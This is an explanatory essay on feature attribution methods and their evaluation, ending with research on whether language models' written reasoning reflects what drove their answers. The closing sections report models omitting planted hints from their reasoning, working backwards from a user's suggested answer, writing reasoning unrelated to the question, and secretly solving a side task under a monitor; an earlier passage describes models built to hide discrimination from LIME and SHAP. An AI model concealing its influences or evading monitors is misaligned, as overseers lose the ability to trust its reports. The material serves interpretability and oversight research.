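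LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the words that most influenced the prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned from the format of the messages. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain one prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction from an image classifier took about ten minutes.

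### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method SHAP on it, with inputs as the players and the prediction as the proceeds. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are present. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

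φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d - |S| - 1)! / d! · [v(S with i) - v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The bracket is what i adds to the inputs already there. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two inputs can be added in only two orders. If A's income comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and job then raises it to 2. If job comes first, it adds nothing, because it only cancels the constant, and income then adds 2. Averaged over both orders, income contributes 1.5 and job 0.5.

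The number of sets doubles with every input, so 20 inputs need about a million evaluations. Decision trees have a fast exact method, but for most other models, programs sample some of the orders. Lundberg and Lee also found that one choice of weights for the copies makes LIME's fit produce Shapley values. It gives infinite weight to the copies with all inputs on and all inputs off, which forces the formula to match the model's output on both. In A's case, this changes the formula's weights from 5/3 and 2/3 to 1.5 and 0.5.

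### What the axioms settle

Since nobody can look up the true attribution, researchers have tried to justify methods by axioms, which are properties that any reasonable division of credit should have. Four are standard:

- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline's prediction.
- **Null input.** An input that never affects the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the actual input and the baseline, they get equal credit.
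- **Linearity.** If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Removal fails completeness, and so does LIME with the weights used above. Completeness lets people read an attribution as a portion of the change in output, according to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022). Symmetry is needed too, because a method that always lets income arrive first satisfies the other three axioms but gives all of B's score to job, although B has 1 on both inputs. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) used a similar fixed order to show that symmetry does not follow from Lundberg and Lee's other properties, although Lundberg and Lee had argued that it did.

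The four axioms don't determine a single method, because integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy them but give different results for A. Sundararajan and Najmi identify further axioms that separate the two. One of these, proportionality, applies when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, and the scorer meets both conditions. It requires credit in proportion to the inputs' values, so income should get twice as much as job. Integrated gradients satisfy this axiom, with 4/3 for income and 2/3 for job, but Shapley values don't.

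Under demand monotonicity, the axiom that favours Shapley values, raising an input should never reduce its credit if raising it never lowers the output. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, what the customer asks for and what the customer can afford. With a baseline of zero, a customer who asks for 1 and can afford 3 gets 1. Integrated gradients credit all of it to the request, since the request was the limit. If the customer asks for 4, the loan rises to 3, but the request's credit falls to zero because affordability is now the limit. Shapley values would split the loan equally both times. In their paper on integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods' results somewhat subjective in a case like this, which seems right. A customer who wants to know what held the loan down will find the integrated gradients result more useful.

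Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two programs with the same output for every input get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP also meets this condition, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass credit back layer by layer, do not. Attributions that meet the condition don't depend on incidental programming choices, but they also can't show which of the two equivalent formulas for the score, described earlier, the bank is using.

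### Choosing the baseline

The axioms take the baseline as given. If B is the baseline, income gets the whole difference of one point, as in the earlier comparison of the two applicants. Time in a job gets zero, but that doesn't mean the model ignores it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no information, such as a black image for an object recogniser. Requiring a score near zero doesn't narrow the choice much. An applicant with an income of 1 and no time in a job also scores 0, and with that baseline both methods split A's score equally, 1 and 1. Requiring a baseline without information can have odd effects, because an input equal to its baseline value always gets zero credit. With a black baseline, a completely black pixel gets no credit even when it belongs to the object.

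For loans, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get no credit, so the attribution covers only details the applicant can act on. This helps the applicant plan but could hide age discrimination, since age would get zero credit even if the bank penalised it heavily. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask researchers to report the baseline and other choices along with the scores.

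### When inputs go together

A program can average over many past applicants instead of using a single baseline. Its designer must then choose how to handle correlations between inputs. Suppose half the bank's past applicants were exactly like A and the other half had zero on both inputs. The average score is 1, so the explanation must account for a one-point difference between A's score and the average.

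One option is to ignore the correlation between income and job. To remove job, the program keeps A's income of 2 and draws a job score from all past applicants, whatever their income. Income then gets 0.75 and job 0.25. The calculation uses scores for people with high income and no time in a job, and for people with low income and a long time in a job, although no such person ever applied.

The program can instead keep the correlation by drawing a job score only from applicants whose income is also 2, all of whom have a job score of 1. Knowing either input is then as good as knowing both, so each gets 0.5. Suppose that everyone like A also owned a home, that nobody else did, and that the scorer has no input for home ownership. If the program treats home ownership as a third input, all three get 1/3, even though the scorer never uses home ownership. Breaking the correlation would give it zero.

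In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues observed this on real data. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received credit when they kept the correlations. They argue for breaking correlations to explain a particular model and keeping them to learn about the world from data.

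Their two experiments are consistent with this. On loan data, changing each applicant's top-ranked inputs to the average lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations. For a linear model, that version's score is the effect of changing an input to its average, so this result was almost guaranteed. The other experiment, which is better evidence, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that keeps correlations found more of the 40, because it gave some credit to informative genes that the model did not use.

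The two sides disagree about what this credit means for detecting discrimination. Chen and colleagues suggest that credit for an excluded input can reveal that a model depends on it through correlated inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that it could mislead an auditor into thinking the model uses the excluded input itself. An auditor can avoid this mistake by computing credit twice, once with the correlations between inputs kept and once with them removed. An input that gets credit only when the correlations are kept predicts the score but isn't part of the model's formula.

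Keeping correlations is also harder because the program needs enough similar applicants. If each of A's details were so precise that only A matched it, such as an income recorded to the penny, all the details would get equal credit, however the model used them. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise produced this result on data from 442 diabetes patients. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with correlations kept but approximated it by assuming inputs are independent, so two analysts who both report "SHAP values" may have computed different things. *Causal Shapley Values* describes a third version, which also counts one input's real-world effects on another.

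### The smallest change that reverses a decision

An applicant refused a loan may care less about how much each input contributed to the decision than about what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling the applicant this, for example that they earn £30,000 and would have received the loan if they had earned £45,000. Such a counterfactual explanation describes a change to some inputs, ideally the smallest one, that would have produced a different result with the other inputs held constant.

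Suppose the bank approves scores above 1.5. A has 2 and passes. To fail, A would have to lose half a point, and there are many ways to do that:

- Income falls from 2 to 1.5.
- Job falls from 1 to 0.5.
- Both fall by 0.25.

These changes are equally small if their size is the sum of the changes to each input. The third is the smallest by straight-line distance, at about 0.35. If income varies twice as much as job among applicants, and the bank measures each change relative to how much that input varies, lowering income is the smallest change.

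Income's Shapley value is three times that of job, but raising either by half a point has the same effect on the decision. B, who has a score of 1, needs just over half a point more and can gain it on either input. An applicant who took A's Shapley values as advice would wrongly conclude that raising income helps more than raising the job score by the same amount.

For larger models, Wachter and colleagues search for a changed input x' that minimises

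λ · (f(x') - target)² + d(x, x')

where d is the distance from the actual input x. They raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. Different starting points can lead to different answers, and they recommend giving people several of these. In a neural network, finding the exact minimum is generally intractable, as the complexity results for minimum changes suggest.

The choice of distance measure d strongly affected the counterfactuals for a model that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual that gave this student an average prediction had a grade average of -1.6, which is impossible. When Wachter and colleagues divided each change by how much that input typically varied, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell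 to 32.4. For black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the model depended on race.

These explanations assume that one input can change while the others stay fixed. But someone who changes jobs for a higher income may have their time in the current job reset to zero, which would offset some of the gain in their score. Wachter and colleagues regard detailed models of such effects as unnecessary for their purpose. Leaving them out is reasonable for someone checking whether the bank used a wrong figure, but less so for someone planning their next application.

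### Long prompts and long answers

A chatbot's input may contain a question and a hundred retrieved documents, and its output may run to several paragraphs. Researchers usually treat each passage as one input. They also need a single number to explain. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the probability that the model would generate the whole response R from the context C and the query Q:

p(R | C, Q) = the product of p(each token | C, Q, earlier tokens of R)

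If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in ten billion, so it is easier to work with the logarithm. Removing a passage from the input and recalculating the answer's log probability shows how much the passage supported the answer's exact wording. The passage gets credit even if the model would have made the same point in other words without it.

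Each removal requires another run of the model, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes, and every new answer needs a new set of runs. Removing a hundred passages one at a time takes a hundred runs, while computing exact Shapley values would take about 10³⁰. Shapley values are attractive because passages often work together. In an example from *TracLLM* (2025), a model needs two texts to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. Shapley values can be estimated by sampling the orders in which passages are added, but sampling only a few orders makes the estimates inaccurate, and sampling many is slow. TracLLM searches for the important passages in stages instead, but according to *AttnTrace* (2025) it still takes hundreds of seconds per answer.

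Testing each item separately takes more computation as prompts get longer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes outputs to a model's internal components, says the computation scales with the number of items times the square of the prompt's length. If the items are passages of a fixed size, doubling the prompt's length also doubles the number of passages, so the tests would take eight times as much computation. The paper's method instead calculates a score for every component from a single backward pass.

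Attention weights are another shortcut, since the model computes them anyway. AttnTrace uses them to trace an answer back to passages that an attacker has planted. In earlier tests, attention was accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* addresses this by learning how much weight to give each attention head, using the results of actually removing parts of the input as training data. Those removal runs take a lot of computation, but they are then needed only once per model instead of once per answer.

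*TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values quickly by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, which compares each generated token with stored tokens from the context. The values are exact for this replacement, so they explain the original answer only as well as the replacement imitates the language model. *MaxShapley* (2025), which divides credit among the sources behind a search answer, reports that the order of the sources can affect their scores, so the researchers shuffled the sources before each call. Several of the methods they compared also gave small scores to irrelevant sources, so the researchers set any score below 0.05 to zero.

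A passage may also state something that the model already learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to distinguish passages that influenced an answer from those that merely agreed with it. In its version of TokenShapley, a passage counts as having influenced the answer if its share of the total score is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. But the shares add up to one, so at least one passage always reaches 1/k, even if the answer came entirely from training. Removing all the passages at once is a better first test. If the answer stays just as probable, the model didn't need any of them.

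## How can an attribution be checked?

There is usually no right answer to compare an attribution with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew which inputs mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. Even the bank's scorer, with its one-line formula, gave six different attributions for applicant A, each correct for a slightly different question. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, most quality measures therefore give only a rough idea of how a method compares with other methods.

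One easy check is whether the scores add up to the change in the output. But Sarpong and Commey note that every method satisfying completeness passes automatically, so we can't use it to choose between integrated gradients and Shapley values. More demanding tests involve changing the model or the input and observing what happens.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which show an attribution for an image by highlighting the most important pixels. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise,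 and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. A viewer could easily find such a map convincing, because a bird classifier could plausibly use the outline of a bird.

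With integrated gradients, the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative scores broke down almost immediately. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which doesn't depend on the weights. For the same reason, a white digit on a black background always stands out when the baseline is black.

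Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the test because of the choice of images, even if it doesn't ignore the model. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a random network's map and a correct map of the trained network may both highlight the digit. They therefore built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each picture paired two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

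The test can also reward bad maps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of noise get close to the best possible score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. A faithful map should stay partly the same when later layers are randomised. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, the later layers can't use it, whatever their weights. Many networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomising one layer may leave the output largely intact. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. That is a sensible use of the test, though Yona and Greenfeld's results mean that failing on one task isn't enough to reject a method.

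### Removing the top-ranked inputs

Another approach is to delete the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and measure how far the model's output or accuracy falls. A good ranking should cause a steep fall. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this kind of test, even though it does poorly on randomisation tests.

The result depends on what replaces the deleted inputs. When zeros replaced A's details, removing income lowered the score more than removing job did. If the bank instead uses the details of someone with an income of 2 and no time in the job, removing income changes nothing, while removing job still lowers the score by 1. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of attribution methods for images are also highly sensitive to the choice of replacement.

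Deletion also produces inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on a standard image classifier that was right 76.68 per cent of the time on intact photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a network trained from scratch on photographs altered in this way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures rather than from lost information.

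Their remedy, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 50 per cent, with a constant colour.
3. Train new networks on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random deletion.

The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than random deletion on three large sets of photographs. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the attributions of 15 noisy copies of each image, did far better.

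Although retraining solves one problem, it produces a different network from the one the attribution was meant to explain. Suppose every past borrower's income score equals their job score. If the bank deletes income and retrains, the new scorer can use job instead and predict just as well. ROAR would suggest that income didn't matter, although the original scorer gave it a weight of 1. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that inputs can be redundant and propose looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as more of the redundant inputs are removed.

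A good ROAR score also doesn't prove that a saliency map reflects the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred saliency maps before scoring them. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A simpler experiment suggests that the reason is the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71 per cent accurate when a random half of the pixels was deleted, but 28 per cent accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was deleted. Neither deletion used any information about a model, but a missing bird is harder to fill in than scattered pixels, which can be inferred from their neighbours. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two most successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the deleted area may explain some of that success.

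### Models with a known answer

Researchers can build a test case where they already know the right answer, as in Yona and Greenfeld's espresso task. Hooker and colleagues built another to check their own test. They fitted a linear model to generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They then deleted inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained the model it didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

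A method that fails on such a case is clearly faulty, but success on a simple case doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a large network. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on synthetic and real tables and found that no method was best under all conditions. It recommends that software show users how accurate each method has been, since choosing a method by reputation can produce plausible but wrong explanations.

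These tests also assume that nobody designed the model to defeat them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can decide real cases purely on race while LIME and SHAP produce innocent-looking explanations of it. A regulator therefore can't clear a lender of discrimination based on these attributions alone.

### When methods disagree

Without a right answer to compare against, people often run several methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such tools. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They cared whether two methods picked the same top inputs, put them in the same order and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the output.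 They didn't mind differences in the numbers themselves, which they regarded as not comparable between methods.

Krishna and colleagues defined measures for these concerns. For example, feature agreement is the fraction of the top k inputs that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared inputs that both methods rank in the same position. Most of the attributions for applicant A agree by such measures, because nearly all of them put income first.

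Results on real models were less reassuring. The researchers applied six methods to a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk category from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into large segments, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But for single pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image, was 0.001.

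Some of this conflict is harmless. On the COMPAS data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This makes sense because the first pair measures the effect of a small change in the input, while the second divides a total among the input features.

The way people choose between conflicting results is more worrying. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. About a third of the reasons they gave for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that it matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict,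 and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Choosing the more intuitive explanation defeats much of the purpose. LIME was useful on the classifier of messages about religion because nobody expected "Posting" to matter. Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence, because engineers can produce it deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to adjust how much the methods disagree when training the model.

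### What an attribution cannot tell you

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on what anyone can infer from some of the most popular attribution methods. They consider a person who sees only the attribution and wants to know how a small change in one input would affect the model's output. For example, a borrower may ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower their score.

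The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- **The method** satisfies completeness. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's credit must also depend only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- **The input** can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the person is asking about.
- **The model** could be any of a rich class, which includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks can represent these.

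Suppose the borrower has some rule for reading the attribution, such as "a positive score means that more income helps". Let r be the rule's chance of correctly answering "rises", in the worst case among all models whose output rises near the borrower's income. Let q be its worst-case chance of correctly answering "falls" when the output falls. The theorem states that

r + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1/2 + 1/2, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. In this sense, no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. The theorem doesn't imply that attributions are random numbers, or that they mislead people half the time in practice.

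A model with one input is enough to show why. Suppose income is 2 and the baseline is 0. By completeness, income's attribution must be the model's output at 2 minus its output at 0, whatever happens in between:

| Model's output | Just around an income of 2 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| income | Rises | 2 |
| 3·income up to 1, then 4 - income | Falls | 2 |
| 2·income up to 1, then always 2 | Stays flat | 2 |
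| 2 - income up to 1, then income | Rises | 0 |

A borrower who sees an attribution of 2 can't tell the first three models apart. If the rule returns "rises" with probability p for an attribution of 2, the first model limits r to at most p, and the second limits q to at most 1 - p. The last model has an attribution of zero although its output responds to income. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that mistakenly treated Shapley values near zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results. Their full proof constructs models with matching attributions for any input and any pair of behaviours by changing the model far from the point of interest.

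To test attribution methods on models trained in the ordinary way, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising an input by up to 10 per cent of its range increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images, where each input was a single pixel.

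*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. Suppose income and job nearly always match, so that a model with weights of 1.1 on income and 0.9 on job predicts as well as one with the weights swapped. A faithful ranking puts income first for the first model and job first for the second, so it isn't stable. A bank that retrains its model every month could therefore give the same applicant a different main reason from one month to the next, even though each explanation is faithful to that month's model. The bank could avoid this by reporting the two inputs as tied.

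### Which uses survive

Defenders of attribution can reply that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a question these methods aren't meant to answer. In the first three models in the table, the output at an income of 2 is two points higher than at 0, and the attribution correctly shows this. Anyone who wants to know about a particular alternative can make it the baseline. If the baseline differs from the applicant only in income, income's credit is exactly the effect of that change.

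This reply is right, but it also shows how little the method adds in that case, because running the model twice gives the same number. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something similar: state the task exactly, then query the model as often as the task requires. To find out whether an output depends on one input, try random values of it within a range of length δ. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, a bump of height ε must be about 2ε/L wide, so a single try hits it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). After n tries, the chance of detecting the bump is

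1 - (1 - 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If each try has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the bump, 22 tries will detect it about 90 per cent of the time. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together. One example with ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs. The plain gradient is enough for very small changes, and most attribution methods give the right answer for a linear model.

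Large models can't be queried exhaustively, but attributions can help researchers decide what to test first. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested how well they do this for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, comparing each feature's attribution with the effect of steering the model with that feature. For both SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation between the attribution and the size of the effect was 0.26 to 0.28, which is better than chance but modest. Neither method reliably predicted the direction of the effect. In the linear version of the experiment, the weights of a simple probe did predict the direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

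The evidence therefore supports using attributions to identify features that may have influenced a prediction. An engineer who sees "Posting" at the top of LIME's list can delete the word and run the classifier again to see whether the prediction changes.

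## Does a language model's own account explain its answer?

The bank's scorer can't describe how it works, so to find out why A got a 2, someone has to do the sum or rerun the formula with different inputs. A language model will explain its answer in ordinary sentences if asked, and reasoning models write out steps before they answer. If people could trust these accounts, they would rarely need to compute an attribution.

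There are three kinds of account, and each can go wrong in its own way:

- **Reasoning written before the answer**, often called a chain of thought. The model processes these steps again as it writes each new word, so they can affect the answer.
- **A justification written afterwards.** This can't have affected the answer. It is accurate only if the model has some information about its own processing, or happens to guess well.
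- **A reading of the model's activations** by a separate tool. This doesn't depend on what the model wrote, but the tool can make mistakes of its own.

### Planting a hint

The standard way to test a model's written reasoning is to add something to the input that changes its answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a bank gives a language model applicant A's file, and the model approves the loan. The bank then adds a line saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model refuses. If the model's reasoning discusses only A's short time in the job, it has left out something that changed the decision. The bank can discover this without knowing anything about the model's internals.

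Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A), then asked a new question. Asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible, a model correctly explained that the eighteen is part of a football pitch, but after seeing the pattern it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf, and chose (A), "implausible". Various hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the hint.

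Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For hints that presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

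These rates correct for answers that change by chance. Suppose there are four options, and adding a hint moves 20 per cent of answers to the suggested option and 2 per cent to each of the two other alternatives. Chance probably explains about 2 of the 20 percentage points, and the hint explains the other 18. If the hint appears in the reasoning for 9 of the 20 points, the corrected rate is 9/18, or 50 per cent.

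Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it omitted the hint and 1,439 when it mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving out hints to save space. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set. In a separate experiment, a model rewarded for following hints to wrong answers learned to follow them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of six settings it mentioned them in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

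Failing the test proves that the written reasoning left something out. The written steps may still have affected the answer, because the hint may have tipped a close decision that also rested on them. Even when a model passes, the rest of its reasoning may be unfaithful, since the test covers only the influence that the researchers planted.

Sometimes researchers can see what happened inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by five and confirmed the 4. The researchers' attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's answer by five to get the 0.8.

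### Answers that need no written steps

Written reasoning should be most informative when a model can't reach the answer without it, because the necessary steps then have to appear in the text, but newer models need it less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, reads only the first model's reasoning and judges what influenced the first model or what it did. Some tests plant a hint, while others ask which method the model used on a maths problem or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

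By this measure, Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but it remained on two. One of those two used health questions with a patient's opinion as the hint. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers on this test mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so for some questions the reply to the user may show what influenced the answer better than the reasoning does.

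The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra solves competition maths problems without writing out any steps. It measured a problem's length by the time a human needs to solve it, and estimated the length at which a model that must answer immediately is right half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Lindsey noted that Claude Mythos 5.2 has improved in the same way.

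Astra can even write reasoning that has nothing to do with the question. When it was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about something else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. A wider test gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent.

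OpenAI researchers also told Astra to solve a maths problem secretly while doing a programming job, and chose problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. A monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and actions always caught it. So written reasoning remains good evidence for long calculations, but its absence is weak evidence about a decision that a model can make in one step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading what they write.

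### Adding 36 and 59

Justifications written afterwards are easier to get wrong, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a simple example. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two sets of features working in parallel:

- One set estimated the size of the total. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums of about 92.
- The other set found the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

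The two paths together determine the answer, though neither does alone. Among any ten consecutive whole numbers, only one ends in 5, and the one closest to 92 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. The researchers suggested that the model learned to describe addition in training by imitating explanations people had written, but separately had to find its own way of producing the right digits.

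The model also uses the last-digit feature more widely than its schoolbook account would lead anyone to expect. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article from its volume number. Volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960 dates from 1995, because 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The same words could be faithful if they came before the answer. If the model wrote "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could use those digits to work out the rest. A researcher could test this by changing the 15 to 14 and letting the model continue.

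### Injected concepts

The addition case shows that a model can misdescribe its own processing. It doesn't show that models have no access to it at all. In 2025 Jack Lindsey tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

1. Record a model's activations for a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that stands for the concept.
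2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into it.
3. Add the vector to the model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

When Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named it in about 20 per cent of trials. It was one of the two best models. In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought about loudness or shouting.

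Lindsey ran several controls to rule out other explanations for the model's apparent success. In 100 trials with nothing injected, Opus 4.1 never reported an injected thought. The vectors might have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so Lindsey also injected them while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not answer yes more often. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output.

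In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that point, the model more often said it had intended the word and gave a reason. Its reports therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, as real introspection would require, although the reasons it gave were made up.

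This is good evidence that some models have limited access to their own states. But a success rate of 20 per cent under the best conditions is far too low to rely on for an explanation, and noticing a planted concept is much easier than reporting the two paths a model uses to add numbers.

### Turning activations into sentences

A separate tool avoids relying on what the model reports. In Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, researchers at Anthropic describe one that turns activations into readable text. Such tools are part of the reason the company's interpretability team changed its aim. A natural language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the model under study:

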